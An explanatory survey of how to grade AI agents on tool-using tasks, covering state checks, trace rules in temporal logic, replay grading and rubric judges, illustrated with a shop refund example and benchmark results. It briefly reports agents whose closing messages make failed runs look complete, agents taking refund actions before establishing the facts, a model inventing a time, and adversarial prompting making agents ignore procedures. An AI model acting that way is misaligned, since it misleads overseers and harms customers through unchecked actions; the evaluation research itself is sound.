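An agent's closing message is weak evidence that it did the work. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many looked complete. In 84.86% of the runs, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a closing message and no outstanding question. In 67.24%, it also called a tool that changes records, and its last tool result contained no explicit error. A grader that checked only for these three signs would have passed two thirds of the failures. These checks are deliberately crude, and a judge reading the whole conversation would do better, but none of them compares the records with what the customer wanted.

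Ye and colleagues record three kinds of evidence independently of the agent's account:

- The execution trace contains the agent's messages, tool calls and results.
- The service-side logs contain the requests that each simulated service received. The services run outside the agent's container and log from the moment they start.
- The snapshots capture the environment after the run, including the files the agent produced.

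The trace, the service's log and the final records can each reveal something that the others miss. For example, if the agent calls the refund tool once, the connection times out, and the harness silently resends the request, the trace will contain one call, the payment service's log two requests, and the final records two $40 refunds. A developer who saw only the records would know that the customer had received $80 but might blame the agent for asking twice. The log also keeps requests that the service refused.

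Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much a grader misses without this evidence. They gave a language-model judge the full conversation, including every tool call, and the normal grader's source code, withholding only the service-side logs and the snapshots. Across more than 2,000 traces from five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the normal grader found (44%). It also missed 15 of 118 robustness problems (13%), which are failures to recover from errors such as a service refusing a request.

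But the experiment changed both the evidence and the grading method. The normal grader finds safety violations by using a program to match the arguments of tool calls, and those arguments were in the conversation that the judge read. Ye and colleagues attribute the misses to the judge, which couldn't apply the rule reliably and sometimes made excuses for the agent. The safety result is therefore a better argument for letting programs apply exact rules than for keeping logs and snapshots. A fairer test of the logs would have given the same judge both versions of the evidence. Examples like the repeated refund, where the conversation doesn't contain the answer, are a stronger reason to record logs and snapshots.

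### Three ways to check the records

Once the evaluator has the records from before and after a run, it can use any of three common methods to decide whether the changes were right. As an example, three agents handle the lamp return. The first does it correctly. The second refunds $65 in total, $40 for the lamp and $25 for the kettle the customer is keeping. The third does everything correctly and adds a note to the order saying the customer confirmed the return.

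| Record | Before | Correct run | $65 run | Correct run with a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Delivered | Returned | Returned | Returned |
| Kettle | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| Refunds to original card | None | $40 for lamp | $40 for lamp, $25 for kettle | $40 for lamp |
| Notes on the order | None | None | None | "Customer confirmed return of lamp" |

**Matching the whole database.** The designer carries out the reference solution once and saves the resulting records. After each run, a program computes a hash of the agent's final records, a short code that changes if any value in them changes, and compares it with the hash of the saved records. The hash must leave out values that differ on every run even when the agent acts correctly, such as the time of the refund. This method passes the correct run and fails the $65 run, but it wrongly fails the run with the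 note because the hashes don't match.

**Targeted assertions.** The designer writes a short program that tests particular facts about the final records. For the lamp return, it might be:

```python
assert item(1042, "lamp").status == "returned"
assert any(r.item == "lamp" and r.amount == 40 and r.card == "original"
           for r in refunds(1042))
assert item(1042, "kettle").status == "delivered"
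```

The correct run passes, and so does the run with the note, because no assertion checks notes. But the $65 run also passes, because the lamp has its $40 refund, the kettle is still marked delivered, and no assertion checks for a second refund. The second assertion would have caught a single refund of $65.

A program compares the data before and after the run and lists every row the agent added, deleted or altered, again leaving out values such as timestamps. The designer supplies a list of required changes and a list of permitted ones. A run passes if the agent made all the required changes and every other change is on the permitted list.

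| Change | Status on the designer's list | Correct run | $65 run | Correct run with a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp: delivered to returned | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One $40 refund for the lamp, original card | Required | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One new note on order 1042 | Permitted | No | No | Yes |
| $25 refund for the kettle | Not listed | No | Yes | No |

This method passes both correct runs and fails the $65 run.

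| Run | Right verdict | Whole database | Targeted assertions | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| $65 refunded | Fail | Fail | **Pass (wrong)** | Fail |
| Correct, with a note | Pass | **Fail (wrong)** | Pass | Pass |

The before-and-after comparison gets all three right only because the designer anticipated that an agent might add a note. An agent that instead opened a support ticket to record the return would fail if tickets weren't on the permitted list, just as it would under whole-database matching. The list can also permit harmful changes. A note containing the customer's full card number would count as "one new note on order 1042" and pass, unless another check covered its text.

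Adding an assertion that the refunds on order 1042 add up to $40 would catch the second agent, but another agent might refund an item on a different order. Targeted assertions catch only the harms their author thought of. With the other two methods, any unexpected change fails the run until somebody decides that it is harmless. That seems the better default where money or private data is involved, because a developer can notice a wrongly failed run and fix the list, but nobody is likely to recheck a run that wrongly passed.

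ThinkingBox compares the whole database with the expected result and lists the differing fields for diagnosis. Li and colleagues therefore left out tasks with several defensible outcomes. Of their failed runs, 77.61% had a wrong value in some field, 25.36% lacked an expected change, and 43.30% contained an extra one. These categories overlap, and the method can't distinguish harmless extra changes from harmful ones. Still, extra changes were common enough that checking only for the expected changes would be risky.

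The bakery order from MultiVerse shows how correct runs can differ. The reference solution set a preparation alarm for 3:45 a.m. and marked the customer's deposit as paid. The agent that asked for the quantities set its alarm for 3:00 and marked the deposit as pending. Both versions were acceptable, because the alarm only had to ring before the 5:00 delivery and the task included no information about the deposit. Requiring an exact match with the reference would have rejected the agent's version. The benchmark's assertions instead required an alarm before 5:00 and the right quantities, and accepted both "6" and "6.0".

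### Finding assertions that are too strict

Targeted assertions can also reject good work. One MultiVerse assertion looked for "7:30" in an email and would have failed an agent that wrote "19:30". Another rejected a message postponing a deployment because it contained the words "deploy tonight". The designers can't foresee every acceptable wording, and reading tens of thousands of runs to find the bad assertions would take too long.

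Yang and colleagues found many of them by checking the records twice. Besides the assertions, each task has a language-model judge that receives the database changes from the agent's run and from the reference solution, but not the trace. It decides whether the agent's changes satisfy the request, using written criteria and allowing for valid alternatives. This resembles the before-and-after method, except that a language model decides which differences matter. A run must pass both checks and any others that apply.

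The researchers compared the assertions with the judge on 19,850 attempts by ten models. The assertions rejected 561 attempts that the judge accepted, and the judge rejected 998 that the assertions accepted. Based on a language model's review of a sample of these disagreements, the assertions wrongly rejected an estimated 415 or so attempts (2.1% of the total), and the judge about 523 (2.6%). Many of the judge's other rejections were presumably useful, since the assertions test only the most obvious requirements. For example, the corrected time assertion still accepts an email that says 7:30 in the morning.

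Over several rounds, the researchers reviewed the suspect assertions, loosened the faulty ones, and ran the new versions on the reference solutions and on the final records saved from earlier attempts. The saved records let them rescore an attempt without running the agent again.

The method relies on disagreements between the assertions and the judge, so it can't find errors they share, such as both accepting the kettle refund. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. In a separate audit of 200 attempts, human reviewers agreed with its majority verdict in 195. In the other five, the judge passed attempts that should have failed. If it also wrongly rejected 2.6% of attempts, as the language model's review suggested, the audit should have contained about five wrongful rejections, but the reviewers found none. They saw one of the judge's verdicts and its explanation before giving their own opinion,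 which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Rebuilding the result from the agent's files

For some tasks, the environment the agent leaves behind is the wrong thing to check. Suppose an agent has to configure a web service and its database. It gives up on the configuration files and starts the database by hand. Everything now works, but the next time somebody deploys the service from those files, the database won't be there.

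Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, address this with replay grading. Their 136 tasks ask agents to write or repair the files from which a system is built and started, using tools such as Docker and Kubernetes. When the agent submits its work, the grader:

1. collects only the kinds of file that the task declared in advance, such as build instructions and monitoring settings;
2. shuts down the environment in which the agent worked;
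3. places the collected files over a clean copy of everything else and deploys the system in a fresh environment;
4. runs the hidden checks on the new deployment.

They write the score as

$$s(w') = \Phi\big(C, \mathrm{Deploy}_E(\Pi_g(w'), F)\big)$$

where $w'$ is the agent's workspace, $\Pi_g$ keeps only the declared files, and $F$ is the clean copy of everything else. $\mathrm{Deploy}_E$ builds and starts the system in the fresh environment $E$, and $\Phi$ turns the results of the checks $C$ into a score. Anything that $\Pi_g$ discards cannot affect the score. The database started by hand earns nothing, and neither does a change to the application's own code that makes a broken service report itself as healthy.

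The task instructions state that the grader will redeploy the agent's files. Without this notice, the agent could reasonably stop once the live system worked. The instructions don't specify exactly what the checks will test, and Ding and colleagues had some trouble deciding how much to disclose. A service can start, answer one request and crash, so their checks require it to stay ready for a set period. The original specifications for 29 tasks didn't mention that period, and the researchers later added it and ran the models again.

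Replay removes the leftovers of the agent's session, but the new deployment can still behave differently because of network delays or changes in outside software packages. The grader therefore needs its own reliable environment. Replay also suits only tasks whose result is the files themselves. It wouldn't work for the lamp refund, where the result is a change to the customer's account.

### How often program checks agree with people

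Program checks can be wrong even though they are repeatable. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) compared them with human verdicts on tasks in desktop software. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, including browsers, office programs and the 3D modeling tool Blender. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Afterwards, a program inspects the application's data directly, for example by reading a saved spreadsheet or the browser's internal database. In applications where it matters, the benchmark software first tries to save the agent's work, because a correct edit that is only on the screen would be missing from the file.

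People, the programs and a language-model judge each scored completed runs on 120 tasks. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could also ask for more screenshots. The programs agreed with the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the programs agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. But tasks in the benchmark average about seven checks, and one mistaken item can change the verdict on a whole task.

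Many of the judge's difficulties came from the limits of screenshots. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells, the screenshot looks almost the same, but a program reading the file finds one cell filled and the other empty. In a terminal, important output may have scrolled out of view.

The programs did this well only after repair. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple practice tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. They traced 76 of these disagreements to faults in the programs, and an automated procedure fixed 68 of them. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the programs' agreement with those verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The unrepaired programs were therefore only about six percentage points better than the judge, which agreed on 95 of the 120 tasks (79.2%).

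These results apply to judges that work from screenshots. In customer service, a judge can read the changed records as text, as it does in MultiVerse, so the gap may be much smaller. The comparison also favors programs because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that programs could not fully check. Some of those depended on how a drawing looked, such as whether an arrow connected the two intended boxes.

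## Writing rules about the order of steps

The shop's policy includes the rule "no refund before confirmation". A person reading a trace can apply it easily, but a program needs an exact definition of both events. The refund is easy to define because the agent makes it by calling a tool. For the confirmation, the examples below assume that the shop's software records a `confirm` event, with the item and the amount, whenever the customer accepts a specific refund, much as CXBench does with its drafts.

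A good run of the lamp return then becomes a short list of events:

```
verify, open, eligibility, confirm(lamp, 40), refund(lamp, 40), summary
```

### Formulas for common rules

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, provides a notation for rules about such lists. It adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Programs may run forever, but an agent's run ends, so evaluators use a version of the logic for finite traces:

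- $G\,a$ means that $a$ holds at every step from here to the end of the run.
- $F\,a$ means that $a$ holds at this step or some later one.
- $X\,a$ means that there is a next step and $a$ holds there.
- $a\;U\;b$ ("until") means that $b$ happens eventually and $a$ holds at every step before it.
- $a\;W\;b$ ("weak until") means the same, except that $b$ may never happen, in which case $a$ must hold to the end.

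Few people can write these formulas correctly at the first attempt. Process mining, the field that compares business records with the procedures behind them, has a convenient answer in DECLARE, a framework that Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst introduced in 2007. It supplies patterns, and the author of a rule only fills in the steps. Four of them cover most of what the shop might want. (The rule about the summary is an addition to the original task, to illustrate the response pattern.)

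| Pattern | Rule | Formula | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | No refund before a confirmation | $\neg\text{refund}\;W\;\text{confirm}$ | confirm, refund | refund, confirm |
| Response | A summary follows every refund | $G(\text{refund} \rightarrow F\,\text{summary})$ | refund, summary | summary, refund |
| Absence | No refund for the kettle | $G\,\neg\text{refund}_{\text{kettle}}$ | refund lamp | refund lamp, refund kettle |
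| Count | At most one refund | $G(\text{refund} \rightarrow \neg X F\,\text{refund})$ | refund | refund, refund |

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts this approach to agents. Its trace is a list of tool calls, each with its name, arguments, result and position. Besides the operators above, the language has ready-made tests, such as whether the agent called a tool with certain arguments, how many times it called a tool, and whether one call came before another. Rules can also cover every item in a list taken from the trace, for instance "the agent wrote back every file it read". For anything else, the person writing the rule can supply a function that returns true or false.

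Formulas copied from the table into this language can change meaning, because Elkoussy and Perez define its basic test, `Called(refund)`, as true at every step if the agent called the tool anywhere in the run. A response rule built from it would accept a summary written before the refund. To check order, a rule needs a test such as `Before(confirm, refund)` or a custom function that looks only at the current step.

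### Runs in which nothing happens

Suppose an agent verifies the customer, opens the order, apologizes and ends the conversation. The run satisfies the precedence rule vacuously, because an agent that never makes a refund can't make one before the confirmation. The other three rules in the table also hold vacuously, so this useless run gets full marks. Replacing $W$ with $U$ would require the agent to obtain a confirmation, but it still wouldn't require a refund.

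`Before(confirm, refund)` has the opposite problem. It compares the first confirmation with the first refund and is false if either is missing. It fails an agent that did nothing, but also one that correctly declined to refund a lamp past its return date. It is simpler to let the precedence rule pass when there is no refund and use the state check to determine whether there should be one.

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines these checks in a benchmark of more than 900 cases, with 167 tools across seven areas of customer service. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work, states the conditions for each action twice, in plain language for the agent and in code for the grader, and then varies which conditions are true. For example, a user who is old enough, has met the requirements for a driving test and asks for a valid time slot should get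 an appointment, while a user who fails any of these conditions should not. Like the two versions of the lamp task, these cases catch both an agent that always agrees and one that always refuses.

The grader applies three checks to each run:

1. Whenever the agent takes an action, the code determines whether the action was permissible at that moment.
2. After the run, a program compares the database with the one that results from following the coded rules.
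3. A graph of prerequisites shows whether the agent made the lookups on which each action depends.

The graph is needed because an agent can skip a required step and still guess correctly. If it books the driving test without looking up the user's age, and the user happens to be 20, the action is permissible and the database is correct.

Conditions can stand alone, apply together, follow a fixed order, or be alternatives to each other. Alternatives are easy to forget. If the shop accepts either an email address or a phone number as proof of identity, a rule that names only the email tool will fail agents that used the phone number.

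Li and colleagues tested 18 models in 2025. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best, while other strong models passed only 30% to 50% of cases. The researchers also found that adversarial prompting easily got agents to ignore the procedures.

### Confirming the wrong item

Now suppose the agent asks, "Shall I refund $25 for the kettle?" The customer, reading quickly, says yes, and the agent refunds the lamp:

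```
confirm(kettle, 25), refund(lamp, 40)
```

A confirmation came before the refund, so the plain precedence rule passes. The state check passes as well, because the lamp was the right item. But the customer never agreed to this refund. The rule has to tie each refund to a confirmation of the same item and amount:

$$\forall (i, a) \in D:\quad \neg\,\text{refund}(i, a)\;W\;\text{confirm}(i, a)$$

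Here $D$ is the list of items and amounts in the run's refund calls. For the trace above, $D$ contains only the pair of the lamp and $40, and the run fails because no confirmation of that pair came before the refund call. The improved rule still lets one confirmation cover two identical $40 refunds, so the shop also needs the count rule or a state check.

The same problem arises with the facts an agent looks up before acting. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, describe an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. It looks up a different charge, C1, sees $49.99, and refunds that amount on C2. Even if C2 was also for $49.99, the agent hadn't established that. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has a rule for every action $a$ that changes something:

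$$t(r) < t(a)\quad\text{for all } r \in \mathcal{R}(a)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(a)$ is the set of facts the action needs, such as the amount and whether the charge qualifies for a refund, $t(r)$ is the time when the agent established the fact $r$, and $t(a)$ is the time of the action. A program keeps a ledger of each fact the agent has learned, the charge or customer it concerns, and the call it came from. A fact counts only if it concerns the right charge or customer. The results of earlier actions also count as evidence. For example, if a refund returns the reference R42 and the agent must give the customer the reference for that refund, it has to give R42 and not a reference from another refund.

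Lin and colleagues ran five models, each with two harnesses, on the 656 cases in SafeActBench. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 67.2%. When the researchers described an action and asked whether to allow it, this combination was right 97.7% of the time. When it had to gather the facts itself and take one action, it passed 60.3% of the time. The main problem was that agents acted too early. Depending on the model and harness, they acted before establishing all the evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of the single-action runs in which they acted. When they waited, they acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations.

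Some of this apparent haste may reflect disagreement about how much checking is enough. The agents saw the task and the tools but not the grader's list of required facts, so an agent failed if it skipped a lookup it considered redundant. That explanation is harder to apply to another experiment, in which the researchers made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three of the combinations still acted in about half of those cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before acting.

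SafeActBench also includes 175 cases where the right outcome is no action. An agent can't pass these by simply doing nothing, because it must first make the lookups that show why no action is right. Between 21.7% and 62.9% of runs on these cases ended before the agent had made enough of those lookups.

### More than one correct order

A designer who has already written a reference solution may be tempted to use its sequence as the rule. For the lamp, that might be verify, open, eligibility, confirm, refund. Another agent might ask the customer to confirm before it checks eligibility:

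```
verify, open, confirm(lamp, 40), eligibility, refund(lamp, 40)
```

This run breaks none of the shop's rules, but an exact comparison with the reference fails it. A partial order avoids the mistake by listing only the pairs of steps whose order matters:

- verify before open
- eligibility before refund
- confirm before refund

The five steps can be arranged in 120 ways, and 20 of them satisfy these three pairs. Some of the 20 are impossible in practice. If the eligibility tool needs an item number that appears only in the opened order, four remain, including the reference sequence, and they differ only in when the customer confirms.

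If you draw each step as a point, with an arrow from it to each step that must come later, you get a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. A topological order is any arrangement of the steps that follows every arrow. SafeActBench accepts any topological order in its multi-action cases with branching dependencies.

An earlier Apple benchmark, *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), already worked this way, with milestones for each of its 1,032 test scenarios. In one, the user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off. The agent must turn the service on and find the contact, in either order, then send the message, after which the message database must contain the right text and number. The milestones thus include both tool calls and changes of state. A program searches for the best-fitting assignment of milestones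 to turns that the graph allows, then averages how closely the milestones match their turns.

Lu and colleagues also defined minefields, which are events that must not happen:

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}(\text{score}_{M-} = 0)$$

The first factor is the milestone score. The second is 1 if the run hit no minefield and 0 otherwise. In one scenario, the user's question requires the current time, but the agent has no tool to get it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation, so its score was zero. The researchers found a large gap between open and proprietary models. Even the best models of 2024 had trouble with hidden dependencies, like the cellular setting, and with tasks that lacked necessary information.

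*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) ignores the order of tool calls. Agents in this benchmark answer questions from databases and documents, using a collection of more than 8,000 tools in 62 subject areas. The grader reruns the agent's calls and checks whether the responses together contain all the information in the reference responses. A language-model judge decides unclear cases. If the agent found the information, a judge then assesses its answer, and for tasks that restrict which sources the agent may use, a program checks that it consulted no forbidden ones.

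The strongest model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 70.4% of questions that a single specific tool could answer. Its success rate fell to about 50% when it had to combine general-purpose operations, and to 26.0% on tasks that could involve both tools and document search. When a policy made a question unanswerable, ten of the eleven models succeeded less than 8% of the time.

Comparing responses works well for questions, where the order of lookups doesn't matter. It wouldn't work for the lamp refund, because an agent that refunds before asking can receive the same set of responses as one that asks first. The grader would also have to restore the shop's records before it could safely repeat a refund call.

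### Deadlines and exact copies

Getting the order right may not be enough if a result expires. Suppose the eligibility tool returns an approval code valid for 15 minutes, and the refund call must include it. The customer takes 20 minutes to reply. The agent checked eligibility before the refund, as the rule requires, but the code has expired, so the agent should have checked again.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, test this kind of constraint with values such as login tokens and temporary download links. If a service issues a value $o$ at time $t$ with a lifetime $\tau$, and the agent submits $o'$ at time $t'$, the submission passes when

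$$t \le t' < t + \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \text{SHA-256}(o') = \text{SHA-256}(o)$$

SHA-256 is a hash function, so the second condition fails if the agent changes even one character. The two conditions are independent, because an agent can copy an expired code correctly or miscopy a fresh one. A simulated clock makes the timing repeatable.

The researchers ran 38 models on 33 tasks, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 77.8%. These models are older than the current leaders, so the highest rate has probably risen, but the results for the GPT-5 series suggest that this skill doesn't automatically improve with each new version. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in about 75%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's additional failures were mostly failures to preserve values exactly.

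Either the model or the software between it and the service can change a value. The software might shorten a long input or re-encode a web address, and ContractBench reproduces five such alterations. A developer who finds an altered value in a trace should check the harness before rewriting the agent's instructions.

### Turning broken rules into a score

With several rules, an evaluator may want to know how much of the procedure an agent followed. AgentLTL gives each rule a weight $w$ and subtracts the share of the weight that belongs to broken rules:

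$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{broken}} w}{\sum_{\text{all}} w}$$

Suppose the shop gives the identity and eligibility rules a weight of 2 each and the confirmation rule a weight of 4. An agent that refunds too early but obeys the other two rules scores $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$. With equal weights it would score $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$. The score also depends on how many rules the designer writes. Adding two rules of weight 2 that every agent satisfies would raise the 0.5 to 0.67 with no change in the agent's behavior.

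Elkoussy and Perez sort their rules into six groups to keep one mistake from dominating the score. They call the groups layers, but all six concern the process.

| Group | What the rules require | Weight per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | Values stated in the task appear in the calls | 1.5 |
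| 3. Overall sequence | All the reference calls occur in order | 4.0 |
| 4. Order of pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3.0 |
| 5. Counts | The agent makes the right number of each call | 3.0 |
| 6. Exact arguments | All values are right, including computed ones | 1.0 |

Exact arguments have the lowest weight because an early arithmetic error makes every later value wrong. Groups 3 to 5 carry about 73% of the total weight.

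The benchmark uses 12 task templates built from loops, branches and lists. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, calls one tool for each even number and another for each odd one, and then calls a third to add up the results. The tools have uninformative names like `tool_a` and do fixed arithmetic, so a model can't rely on background knowledge. The reference runs contain 2 to 50 tool calls. Seven models each completed 360 runs.

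Models that followed the procedure more closely did not always get the right answer more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but had a compliance score of only 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 for compliance but was right only 43.3% of the time. Every model did worst on the overall sequence, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro got right in 15.3% of cases.

That last figure may partly reflect the mistake of requiring a reference sequence. The rule for group 3 comes from one reference run and allows extra calls but no reordering, even of calls that don't depend on each other. Elkoussy and Perez report that some models made calls in parallel that the procedure listed one after another, and they regard this as a shortcut. The models did disobey the procedure spelled out in the prompts. But the tools only do arithmetic, so the order of independent calls can't affect the result.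 A partial order would have separated these harmless departures from calls made before their inputs existed.

The compliance score can also be used as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward was the compliance score, a quarter depended on the answer, and a quarter depended on how closely the calls matched the reference run. On the full benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, its compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On 39 tasks with patterns it hadn't practiced, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. The model also improved when familiar tasks used new tool names, so it had learned more than a few fixed sequences. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compliance score, because the other parts of the reward also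 taught the model to copy good runs.

### Checking that an answer came from the tools

Rules over a trace can also cover where the content of an answer came from. AgentLTL's grounding rule is

$$\forall e \in \text{ent}(\text{answer}):\; e \in \text{out}(\text{trace})$$

Every name, file path or other identifier in the final answer must have appeared in a tool's output. Elkoussy and Perez tested this rule by asking three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 public code repositories. Only files the agent had opened counted as evidence. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B was right in 49.7% of runs, but none of those answers was grounded. It presumably remembered the popular repositories or guessed from their folder names.

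More answers were grounded when a stricter prompt told the models to answer from what they had read or say they didn't know. For the two larger models, most of the increase came from refusals. "I don't know" contains no identifiers, so it satisfies the rule vacuously, just as the agent that never refunds the lamp does.

The rule is also a weak check on answers that do contain facts. If the agent's return summary recorded a $25 refund, the rule would count the amount as grounded because the kettle in the same order costs $25. A language-model judge that read the whole trace accepted 6.4% of the answers as supported, while the rule accepted 20.9%.

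### Which rules can be decided during the run

A program can check some rules before each call takes effect and block any call that would break them. This is possible if the rule can be broken partway through a run in a way that no later step can fix.

| Rule | When a violation is certain |
|---|---|
| No refund before its own confirmation | At the early refund call |
| No refund for the kettle | At the call that refunds it |
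| Exactly one refund | At the second refund, or at the end if there was none |
| The refund uses an unexpired, unaltered code | At the refund call |
| A summary follows every refund | Only at the end |
| The summary contains only values from tool results | Only at the end, since the agent can rewrite the file |

Being sure that a run has passed often takes longer. The agent could refund the kettle at any moment until the run is over.

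Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of intervening. In the "warn" setting, the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and shows the agent the reason, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. In the "block" setting, the agent can't override the software, and repeated violations of the same rule end the run.

| Model | Compliance: none / warn / block | Correct answers: none / warn / block |
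|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 98.9% / 84.2% / 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43.3% / 40.3% / 41.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 82.8% / 76.7% / 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 50.8% / 91.1% / 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94.4% / 71.1% / 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 32.5% / 30.0% / 27.5% |
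| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 55.6% / 78.6% / 32.5% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points because large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash outweighed losses by the other five models. Blocking reduced accuracy for all seven, mostly because a run that ends early can't recover.

The rules may have caused part of the problem. About 92% of the interventions in the warn setting came from groups 2 and 3, which require certain arguments to appear and the reference calls to occur in order. Under the paper's definitions, an agent can still satisfy both requirements later in the run, so no single call violates them permanently. The software therefore seems to have applied stricter versions of these rules than the ones used for scoring, and it may have interrupted models that were on their way to a correct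 answer.

Stopping a run can also do damage. If the software ends the lamp return after the refund but before the agent marks the lamp as returned, the customer has the money and the records still show the lamp as delivered. Elkoussy and Perez note that a real system might need to undo earlier steps or call in a person. In a test environment that resets after every run, an evaluator can avoid the problem by recording the violation and letting the call go through, so the result describes what the agent does when nothing stops it.

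## Scoring the files the agent produces with rubrics

A program can check the order of two tool calls, but not whether a return summary would be useful to a colleague. Evaluators use a rubric for that, and a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet.

### Writing criteria that two people would judge alike

A criterion such as "The summary is clear, complete and professional" combines three properties and gives readers nothing to compare the summary with. Readers may disagree, for example, about whether a summary is complete if it leaves out which card received the refund.

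To repair the criterion, the designer has to work out what the shop wants from it. Suppose the point is that a colleague can take over the case without reading the conversation. The criterion could then be "The summary says correctly whether staff have anything left to do". This asks about one property, the answer is visible on the page, and the shop's records show whether it is right. It can serve as the least important of four criteria:

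| Weight | Criterion | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The summary gives the correct refund amount | Payment record |
| 3 | The summary names the correct returned item | Order record |
| 2 | The summary says correctly which card received the refund | Payment record |
| 1 | The summary says correctly whether staff have anything left to do | Payment and order records |

The designer has to request these four pieces of information in the agent's instructions, or the rubric will penalize agents for failing to guess that they were required. The score is the share of the total weight that the summary earns, as in AgentLTL's compliance score. A summary that gets only the amount wrong scores 0.6, and one that leaves out only the card and the remaining work scores 0.7. That ordering seems right, because a colleague can look up a missing card but has no reason to doubt a wrong amount.

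The last column of the table affects the result. If the first criterion were "The summary gives the refund as $40", a summary reporting a $40 refund would pass even if the refund call had failed. If the agent refunded $25 for the kettle and accurately reported it, the summary would fail, and the agent would lose points twice for one mistake. Comparing the summary with the payment record avoids both problems, because the rubric then measures whether the summary is true and the state check measures whether the refund was right.

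In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied similar standards to other people's rubrics. They wanted criteria that human annotators could reproducibly label yes or no, so they removed any that asked for a subjective preference, combined several independent conditions, or depended on information the annotators didn't have. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" when the task fixes no date or source.

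Their instructions to annotators are also a good model for a judge's instructions. A paraphrase counts unless the criterion demands exact wording, but an approximate number doesn't satisfy a criterion that gives an exact one. A stated plan to do something is not evidence of having done it. The annotator needs positive evidence that the output meets the criterion, not just the absence of an obvious violation. Under these rules, "forty dollars" would satisfy the first criterion for the lamp, and "about $40" would not.

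### What a program should decide first

Before a judge reads the return summary, a program can check that the file exists, opens, fits on one page and contains "1042" and "40". A page without "40" can't report the refund amount in digits. If "40" is there, the judge still has to decide what it refers to, because the page might give only the lamp's price. If the designer accepts "forty dollars", the program should accept it too.

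*DuMateBench*, a benchmark of 200 office, coding and research tasks reconstructed from real user sessions, clearly separates the two kinds of check. A program first runs 1,257 small checks, about six per task. About 38% test whether a file exists in the right place, 37% whether it contains required content, and 18% whether its format is valid. No judge is needed to score one run, in which the agent generated 20 slides, spent its remaining time looking for text that overflowed the page, and reached the time limit before exporting anything.

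A judge then scores each file on a separate rubric, giving each criterion from 0 to 4 points according to written descriptions of the levels. The judge can also answer that the file doesn't contain enough evidence to assess a criterion, which earns no points. This prevents an agent from gaining by leaving out evidence the judge needs. However, it also penalizes the agent if the evaluation software failed to show the judge part of the file.

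The program checks and the judge's rubric scores can rank models differently, so neither can replace the other. With the agent software Hermes, GPT-5.5 passed 90% of the program checks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 85%, but the judge gave DeepSeek's files a higher average score, 0.81 compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.5's. The checks and rubrics may overlap, because the language model that drafted the rubrics also saw the checks, and a requirement that appears in both is counted twice. For the lamp, the designer can avoid this by using the program's number check only to reject files early and giving it no points.

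### Four ways to show the judge the work

The judge's verdict depends on what it can see. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared four designs:

- AutoRubric reads the trace, including the arguments and results of every tool call, but never opens the files.
- Archipelago finds the files that changed during the run, extracts their contents as text, and gives that to the judge.
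- Agent-as-a-Judge opens files itself, but follows a workflow of locating and reading them that its designers fixed in advance.
- Gandalf, which the researchers built, is an agent that decides for each criterion which files to open and what code to run. It works in the same software environment as the original agent.

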